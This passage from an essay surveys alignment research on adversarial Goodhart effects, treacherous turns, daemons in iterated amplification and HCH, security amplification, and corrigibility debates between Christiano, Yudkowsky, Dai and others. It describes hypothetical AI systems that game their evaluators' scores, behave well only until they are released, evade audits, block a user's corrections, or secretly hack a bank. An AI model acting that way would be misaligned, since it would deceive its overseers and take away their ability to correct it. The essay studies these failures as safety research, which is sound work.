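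Arbital's daemon arises only through heavy optimization, but the conflict over the staircase requires no search. Demski and Garrabrant's version of the problem therefore applies to any agent with parts, even one that programmers write by hand and give exactly the right goal. It also continues after training, because such an agent may create new parts whenever it faces a new task.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

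In all these cases, the agent judges a part by a proxy, a measure that stands in for what it wants. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. Garrabrant's December 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy* divided this effect into four mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave each one a simple mathematical model. Most of the examples below come from the post and concern a coach who uses height as a proxy for basketball skill.

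| Variant | Why the proxy fails | Example | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high score is partly luck | The best player is only 6 ft 3 in, and a random person of 7 ft is probably worse | Find a more accurate proxy |
| Causal | Raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal | Someone takes up basketball in order to grow taller | Check what causes what before acting |
| Extremal | The usual relationship breaks down at extreme values | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 ft 11 in, needed leg braces | Choose a high score, but not an extreme one |
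| Adversarial | Another agent exploits the proxy | Players lie about their height | Keep the proxy secret |

Demski and Garrabrant thought that as optimization becomes stronger, the regressional effect tends to appear first, followed by the causal, extremal and finally adversarial effects. A developer who has dealt with the first three could therefore still be unprepared for the fourth.

In the regressional case, the proxy M is the true value G plus a random error X. If G and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, then:

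Expected G, given a score of m = m × variance of G / (variance of G + variance of X)

When the variances are equal, the fraction is one half. A candidate with a score of 4 then has an expected value of 2, because on average half of its score is due to luck.

With this correction, a developer knows how much to expect from the winner, but the winner stays the same because halving every score preserves their order. Correcting for another kind of error can change the winner. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, the true value has a variance of 1 and the error is always either +10 or −10. A candidate that scores −8 is then better than one that scores 9, because their true values are almost certainly 2 and −1.

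### An optimizer among the candidates

Suppose some engineers score 1,000 ordinary programs. Each score is the program's true value plus an error, and both have a variance of 1. The best program scores 4.6. Because the variances are equal, the engineers halve this and expect a value of 2.3. Now suppose they also score an optimizer that knows how they score candidates and can set its own score. Its true value is −5, because it will work against them once they install it. It gives itself a score of 6. The engineers halve that to 3 and choose the optimizer over the best ordinary program.

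Halving works for ordinary programs because their errors are random, so a high score is evidence of a high value. The optimizer would have scored 6 whatever its value, so its score is evidence only that it can raise its score. Dividing every score by 10 instead of 2 would not help, because the optimizer would still come first.

The engineers could allow for a possible optimizer. Fewer than one ordinary program in 20,000 would score between 5.5 and 6.5, so if they expect one optimizer in a group this size, a score near 6 is very suspicious. But an optimizer that foresees this can set its score near 4, where about six ordinary programs will also score. If the engineers then choose at random among the programs near 4, they will install the optimizer about one time in seven. This reduces the danger, but the right correction now depends on what the optimizer does, which in turn depends on the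 correction, so the engineers can't work out the right correction from the errors of ordinary programs.

A component may not need to raise any scores to influence the choice. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, an agent narrows the options before someone else chooses among them. Suppose the delivery firm has four equally good route plans. Its measure overrates two and underrates two, and one plan in each pair suits the component that prepares the shortlist. The component keeps the overrated plan that suits it and the underrated plan that doesn't. Half of the shortlist suits it, just as half of the original plans did, so a count would show no bias. But the firm picks the plan with the highest score, which is always the one that suits the component.

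Demski and Garrabrant discussed a partial protection, Taylor's "quantilizer", which takes a distribution of options that people trust and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction f, instead of always taking the top option. If the average error over the whole distribution is at most c, the average overestimate among the quantilizer's picks is at most c/f. By the same reasoning, if one option in 1,000 is hostile and the quantilizer picks from the top tenth, the chance of a hostile pick is at most 1 per cent. Over 100 independent searches, however, the chance of at least one hostile pick could reach 63 per cent. Demski and Garrabrant pointed out that people would still need to find a distribution they could trust, and that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers.

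In his 2017 post, Garrabrant suggested nearly the opposite remedy: choose a very simple proxy and optimize it extremely hard. If someone asks only for the fastest way to reach Mars, a plan to first build a superintelligence with its own aims may lose to a plan to just build a rocket. Christiano's smallest circuits rely on a similar hope, that a hostile program will lose because scheming takes extra resources. Garrabrant stressed that this was not a good plan, only the best he had. The fastest rocket would probably accelerate too hard for its passengers to survive, so a user who avoided adversarial Goodhart this way would run into extremal Goodhart.

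### Why passing tests is not enough

Garrabrant had also identified adversarial Goodhart as the mechanism behind both the malign universal prior and what Bostrom called a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop behaving well. In each case, people want good behaviour forever, but can select only for good behaviour so far. Demski and Garrabrant's August 2020 revision of *Embedded Agency* added a longer argument that testing cannot ensure that good behaviour will last.

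Developers might repeatedly simulate the end of training so that an optimizer waiting for release would reveal itself during a simulation. Demski and Garrabrant expected this to work poorly because machine learning usually rewards good average performance. A good average still allows a few errors at the most damaging moments, as does Solomonoff induction's limit on total error. Developers can't solve this by marking the decisions that matter most, because the optimizer could use the marks to know when to act.

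The two men then considered a much simpler problem, in which developers want a program that prints 1 forever and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. The developers can't understand the code, so they can only watch the output. Let W be the number of steps before a program first prints 0, and let BB(L) be the largest finite W among all programs of length L. To be sure an unknown program of length L is safe, the developers would have to see it print 1 for BB(L) steps. BB is a form of the "busy beaver" function, which eventually grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so no computable testing schedule would be long enough for every L.

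Restricting the developers to short programs helps less than it seems to, because a program of a few dozen characters can print "1" 10^100 times and then print "0". Limits on running time have the same weakness, because this program does very little work at each step. A slightly longer program could print "1" far more times before switching to "0".

Demski and Garrabrant extended the argument to the average case. If all the other programs of length L fail early, the average wait is still about BB(L) divided by the number of programs, and this also grows faster than any computable function. But the average can be far from typical. If 999 programs fail almost at once and one fails after a billion steps, the average wait is about a million steps, although a test of 100 steps would catch nearly all of them. The argument therefore rules out certainty from testing alone, but it doesn't show that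 a program that has passed a long test is likely to fail. That likelihood depends on how often the search finds optimizers that wait. Demski and Garrabrant also pointed out that the problem would be easy if the developers could read the code.

### The lack of a formal model

Demski and Garrabrant described *Embedded Agency* as an informal survey, and its chapter on subsystem alignment has no mathematical model of an agent whose parts conflict. Without such a model, it is hard to say what would count as a solution, or even which cases belong to the problem. In the 2018 comments, nostalgebraist asked whether "subsystem alignment" covered every Goodhart problem in an agent's design or only those that involve intelligent parts. Another reader suggested learning from how company owners try to keep managers loyal to the owners' interests. Manheim replied that economists' models of such relationships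 assume the owner can find a good measure of the goal, which is the step in doubt.

Demski and Garrabrant answered that they were trying to replace confused concepts, not offering a design. They did not expect to trace a particular AI failure to each of their puzzles. That is a reasonable defence of early research, but it makes the work hard to test. There may also be no neat general theory of embedded agents.

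Researchers have formalized Goodhart's law further. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the same basic model, in which a measure equals the goal plus an error. They found only a very weak Goodhart effect when the errors are normally distributed. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the highest scores come mostly from error, and among them a higher score goes with a worse result. A developer who optimizes hard enough would then do harm even without an adversary. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi examined the role of causality in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalizes the law without assuming independence.

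These results clarify the statistical half of the problem. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* had pointed out that Garrabrant defined the adversarial variant by what agents do, but the regressional and extremal variants by statistics. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared a learned measure of quality with the "gold" score it was supposed to predict. The paper says that adversarial effects were not expected, because the models were too weak to carry out adversarial strategies, and warns that its scaling laws might break down for models that could. A formal account of subsystem alignment would have to cover that case, in which the error depends on the choices of a part that knows how the rest of the agent will judge it.

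## Could hostile reasoning appear inside iterated amplification and HCH?

Demski and Garrabrant asked how an agent could safely delegate work to its own parts. Christiano had been developing iterated amplification, a way of training AI that depends on delegating thousands of times. A person and several copies of an AI answer a question together, and developers then train a new AI to answer as that team would. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method for tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. The method builds a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones.

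### A tree of questions

Suppose a town council asks someone whether to build a bridge. She splits the question into smaller ones and gives each to a helper, who may split it again:

- Should the town build a bridge?
  - What would it cost?
    - How much steel would it need?
    - What does steel cost?
  - How many people would use it?
    - How many take the ferry now?
    - How much time would the bridge save them?

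HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealised tree of this kind with no limit on its size. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018) described a man, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had the same machine, so Hugh is in effect consulting copies of himself, who consult further copies. In a stronger version, which Christiano came to prefer, the copies can also talk to one another and share a memory.

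Nobody could assemble such a tree, so iterated amplification approximates it in rounds. Suppose the starting model can do what one person does alone. In the amplification step, a person answers questions with the help of ten copies of this model. In the distillation step, developers train a new model to give the team's answers by itself. In the next round, the person works with ten copies of the new model, each of which does the work of 11 people. After four rounds, one copy of the latest model would stand in for a tree of 11,111 people. But the training only requires the model to give good answers, and it may reach them by reasoning quite unlike the team's.

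### Two ways in

Distillation is a search, so it could produce an unwanted optimizer, or daemon. Training might select a daemon that imitates the team only while it expects developers to check its answers. Each round uses copies of the latest model, so the daemon would then fill every position below the top of the next round's tree.

The tree could also produce a hostile optimizer even if every copy perfectly imitated an honest person. Suppose the person at the top wants the best argument about the bridge. Some copies write a million arguments, others rate them, and the rest pass on the highest-rated one. Each copy follows a sensible rule, but together they are searching for whatever sways the raters, so the winning argument may be manipulative even though nobody set out to write one that was.

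Or suppose the copies look for a short program that predicts the river's level. They test each candidate by doing arithmetic in steps so small that no one sees what the program is doing. The most accurate candidate could contain a hostile reasoner. Christiano had the same worry about programs in the universal prior.

Christiano described both kinds of danger in comments that appear to be his under Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He argued that a daemon has to think about how to subvert the system. If the copies can divide up the work of understanding those thoughts, they can inspect a program before relying on it. But an obfuscated program, for example, can be easy to run and infeasible to understand, so the copies would need some way to reject programs they can't understand.

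### Voting against accidents

Even honest helpers make mistakes, and a large tree gives them many opportunities. Suppose each person in a tree with ten branches and four levels below the top makes a serious error on one question in 10,000:

Number of people = 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111

Chance of at least one error = 1 − 0.9999^11,111 ≈ 67 per cent

If one error can ruin the final answer, this tree of very reliable people will fail about two times in three. Christiano's remedy was reliability amplification, which combines several agents that are usually trustworthy into a group that is trustworthy more often. The simplest version puts three copies at each place in the tree and takes a majority vote, as Taylor's agent did with the stored bits of a goal. With an error rate of p:

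Chance of a wrong vote = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 in 100 million

Chance of at least one wrong vote in the tree ≈ 0.03 per cent

Voting is simple when all correct answers are identical, but honest copies may give different good answers, just as two honest engineers will rarely design the same bridge. So Christiano wanted the copies to discuss the question, make proposals and vote on each other's proposals. This works only if the honest copies can recognise a good proposal and a dishonest copy isn't clever enough to win them over.

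The calculation also assumes that the three copies fail independently. Suppose that one error in 100 comes from a question that every copy gets wrong. Voting can't correct those errors, so the tree will fail about 1.1 per cent of the time, more than 30 times the calculated rate. The average error rate becomes irrelevant if an opponent can look for such questions and ask them. If distillation has produced a daemon, its copies could all act on the same signal and vote the same way.

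### Breaking up an attack

Christiano used "attack" to mean a series of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating. In *Universality and security amplification* (2018), he imagined a clever argument that could persuade him to sabotage his group. Showing it to ten copies of him would just produce ten saboteurs. He proposed security amplification, which aims to make a group harder to attack than any of its members.

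His method let each member see only a small part of a problem. If a letter might contain a manipulative argument, one person would look at a few words and others would work from descriptions of the parts. The letter would still affect the group's answer, but no member would take in the whole argument.

For this to work, the pieces must be simpler than the simplest attack. Christiano measured a question's complexity by imagining that he picked questions at random in many different ways:

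Complexity of a question Q = −log₂ μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the chance of picking Q

A question that comes up once in 1,024 draws therefore has a complexity of 10 bits. Half the time, he would generate a question and then pick one of its sub-questions. If every question has N sub-questions, then for any sub-question Q′:

μ(Q′) ≥ (total chance of all the questions that could lead to Q′) / 2N

With 16 sub-questions, 2N is 32. Splitting a question therefore makes it simpler if all the questions that could have led to the same sub-question are together more than 32 times as likely as the original. "What does steel cost?" might come from thousands of questions, so it reveals little about the question the council asked. A sub-question that repeats most of the original would fail this test. Christiano was sure this was not the right definition of complexity and expected someone to find a better one.

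Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but he did not feel safe assuming this of 10³⁰. Ten people who each wrote a question every 30 seconds would produce about 2 million a year, and he thought that even slight efforts to find attacks would turn them up 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. Developers could therefore run a test equivalent to something like 10⁸ random questions, but not 10³⁰. Testing by people also gives little evidence about attacks that only a far more intelligent opponent would think of, so security depends on keeping the pieces very small.

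### Preserving corrigibility

An instruction can change as it passes down a long chain of delegation, even if everyone in the chain means well. Christiano hoped that a tree of helpers would preserve corrigibility, a willingness to accept and assist correction, though he didn't expect it to preserve an exact account of its user's values. In his post on corrigibility, he used the word more broadly than Soares and his co-authors had in 2015. His corrigible AI would help people find out whether they had built the right AI, fix their mistakes, stay informed and keep control of their resources.

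According to Zhu, Christiano had two intuitions about why corrigibility should be easier to preserve than values. He thought it had a simple core that people could teach to a powerful AI, and that a somewhat corrigible agent would want to become more so. A helper can ask when it is unsure what its user would approve of, and if it worries about misleading the user, it will look for ways it might be doing so. This may correct small errors, but not a confident mistake about what it means for the user to be in control.

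Christiano recognised that a group of corrigible members might not itself be corrigible. Ideas that spread well through the group could come to act like optimizers, as the winning argument about the bridge did. The members could also introduce a bad goal through a series of innocent steps. Suppose one member asks what the user wants and receives a rough description of the user's values. Another then asks which behaviour is best according to that description. The answer may be to stop the user from interfering, because a correction would lead to behaviour that scores worse on it.

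Everyone in this example is honest, so using more honest people would not prevent the problem. Christiano thought the people in the tree would need to understand which kinds of optimization cause such problems, and he expected them to understand this only if theorists made progress first. In April 2018, commenting on Armstrong (2018), *The limits of corrigibility*, he agreed that the concept of corrigibility had "definitely not been pinned down yet". He added that no one had a training method they believed would ensure corrigibility.

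### Checking the imitator

The methods for keeping hostile reasoning out of the tree don't remove a daemon that arises in distillation. Christiano's plan for such daemons relied on the overseer being more capable than the model it was training. The overseer was a person assisted by many copies of the old model, and together they should be able to understand more than the new model could alone. Zhu described the overseer as an auditor who occasionally examines the new model's reasons in great detail and severely penalises any sign of subversion. The model would then behave well even when nobody was checking, just as most people pay their taxes even though audits are rare.

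The threat of an audit might not deter a downstream daemon, which behaves well only as a means to another end. Taxpayers expect the tax office to still be there next year, but a daemon might wait for an action that would leave nobody able to penalise it. The audit also has to reveal the model's real reasons, which Zhu acknowledged was not guaranteed, though he thought honest explanations would probably be the easiest way for the model to earn a high reward.

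Christiano discussed other protections in a post called "Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance", from February 2018. Its aim was to ensure that a model never does anything catastrophic, even on rare inputs, and it accepted that the model would sometimes make harmless mistakes. He considered three approaches:

- **Adversarial training:** an opponent searches for inputs that would make the model behave catastrophically, and developers train the model on what it finds.
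- **Verification:** developers try to prove that no input can lead to a catastrophe.
- **Transparency:** developers examine the model's internal workings for conditions under which it would behave badly.

Christiano imagined a model that kills everyone when it receives an edict signed by the pope. Adversarial training would miss this case, but transparency might catch it. A proof could cover every input, but only if somebody could define a catastrophe precisely enough to prove things about it. Christiano hoped that an amplified overseer would make all three approaches easier, but it can help only if the earlier rounds have kept it trustworthy.

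### Yudkowsky's objections

In a critique written in March 2018 and published with Christiano's replies, Yudkowsky objected that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He compared Christiano's tree to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules to answer questions in Chinese. The room as a whole may understand the questions, but the person inside can't use the room to order the food they like. Similarly, good people who each handle a fragment of a calculation can't apply their morals to a plan that none of them understands.

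Christiano agreed, but said he had never argued that a system is aligned because its parts are. He thought particular optimization pressures make a system misaligned. He wanted to start with weak agents free of such pressures, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. When a commenter accused him of claiming to have removed the pressures, he answered that removing them was his goal. The goal is coherent, but developers would need to distinguish harmful from useful optimization to reach it, and Christiano had no precise test for this.

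Yudkowsky also imagined workers who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and stop working for good at the end of that day. He asked how a large number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that requires calculus. He suspected they could do it only by operating a machine whose reasoning they didn't understand. Others called such workers "human transistors". If he is right, the tree is either too weak to be useful or strong enough to escape its members' control.

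The outcome depends partly on how long each worker has. One commenter found it plausible that 100,000 scientists working one after another for a week each could match one scientist working for a year, but doubted that 10 million scientists with ten minutes each could replace one who had a week, unless they acted like transistors. Christiano believed experiments could settle much of this, and expected good demonstrations of people dividing up hard problems within a year or two. Two years later, in a comment that is evidently his, he admitted that progress had been much slower than he hoped.

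Yudkowsky very much liked the plan's use of exact imitation. An ordinary search for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube can check that the program solves the puzzle, but not that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, because its outputs would have only the properties of the person's own outputs. But imitating someone exactly can be harder than outperforming them. A program that imitates the Japanese Go master Shusaku well enough to fool a scholar would be harder to build than one that beats him. Developers might therefore need a dangerously powerful AI before they could begin the plan.

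Christiano accepted that perfect imitation was unrealistic, and said he was relying on strong overseers and the worst-case techniques instead. He said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if Yudkowsky could show that either was impossible. This answers the objection about imitation but makes the whole plan depend on methods that nobody had yet made to work.

They also discussed training a million different predictors, hoping that at least one was honest, and asking a person whenever the predictors disagreed. Cohen later used a related idea in his imitator. Yudkowsky estimated that exposing one bad predictor might take 14 million samples, each a full day of a person's thought. Christiano thought better mathematics could reduce this to a small, fixed number, but he had become pessimistic about using groups of predictors. He considered a millionfold slowdown unacceptable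 and thought even a tenfold one would almost certainly be too much for developers with less careful competitors.

### What small pieces leave out

William Saunders pointed out in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) that readers had two different overseers in mind. His "high-bandwidth" overseer is a person who may spend 15 minutes to a day on each task and can read whatever fits into that time. His "low-bandwidth" overseer sees only inputs from a small, fixed set. Christiano's range of 10⁸ to 10³⁰ inputs corresponds to phrases of two to about seven words drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary.

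The high-bandwidth overseer can use ordinary human judgement, but a manipulative argument might corrupt one copy and then spread to others. The low-bandwidth overseer is easier to protect, but developers could in principle replace the person with a table of responses to every possible input. Anyone who doubts that many copies of such a table could do science has the same reason to doubt that this overseer could. Saunders became more nervous about Christiano's plan once he realised that its security depended on low bandwidth.

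In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai used translation to explain what might be lost when a task is divided among helpers. A good translator uses knowledge that they can't put into words and can apply only by reading a whole sentence. Helpers who each see one word can't use that knowledge. Christiano had accepted this loss for translation, since the system could learn to consult dictionaries or human translators. Dai argued that people's understanding of how to be helpful, and of when they are taking control away from someone, may also depend on seeing the whole situation.

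Learning corrigibility from outside experts would bring back the same difficulty, because experts who see whole situations are exposed to attack, while showing them only small pieces leaves out what they know. Dai concluded that corrigibility couldn't be learned safely, at least not in any way clear to him.

In the discussion that followed, he gave the example of an AI that he asks to make money. It secretly hacks into his bank because it doesn't know he would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence. In his view, the AI would be incorrigible only if, for example, it had chosen a secret method to avoid being corrected, and he thought such deliberate acts were easier to rule out than ignorance. He also expected a competent AI to know not to rob a bank.

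His distinction makes the task smaller, because a system can be corrigible without knowing everything its user values. But it doesn't fully answer Dai. An overseer that sees seven words at a time still has to notice when a plan would prevent the user from correcting the system, and that may be visible only in the plan as a whole.

### What remained open at the end of 2018

Christiano endorsed Zhu's FAQ of July 2018 as a reasonable account of his views. It describes the research agenda as "not very close" to complete and lists four main open problems:

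1. Guaranteeing good behaviour in the worst case, including preventing daemons in distillation.
2. Extracting useful information from the internal workings of a trained model.
3. Defining corrigibility precisely enough to build agents that are known to keep it.
4. Amplifying abilities without introducing misalignment, and without building an AI out of human transistors.

Both possible sources of a hostile optimizer are on this list, so critics and defenders agreed about much of what was missing, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to supply. Commenting on the FAQ, Yudkowsky compared a corrigible superintelligence to one that reasons perfectly except that it believes 51 is prime. He thought such a mind might be possible, but he expected clear thinking to keep leading it to reject the belief, and he thought examples labelled by people would be very unlikely to produce such a mind.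 Christiano put the chance that alignment methods could keep up with growing abilities, without requiring ever more work, at over one in three, and he took Yudkowsky's figure to be under one in ten.

The paper that Christiano published with Shlegeris and Amodei that October didn't resolve the dispute. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Amodei called their work so far preliminary and said later versions would probably include feedback from actual people. The experiments therefore could not show whether honest people can divide up difficult questions without building something hostile. In 2020, Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* still counted iterated amplification among the major contenders. But *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) reports that earlier work had still not specified goals that are both corrigible and competitive, and proposes a way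 to construct them.
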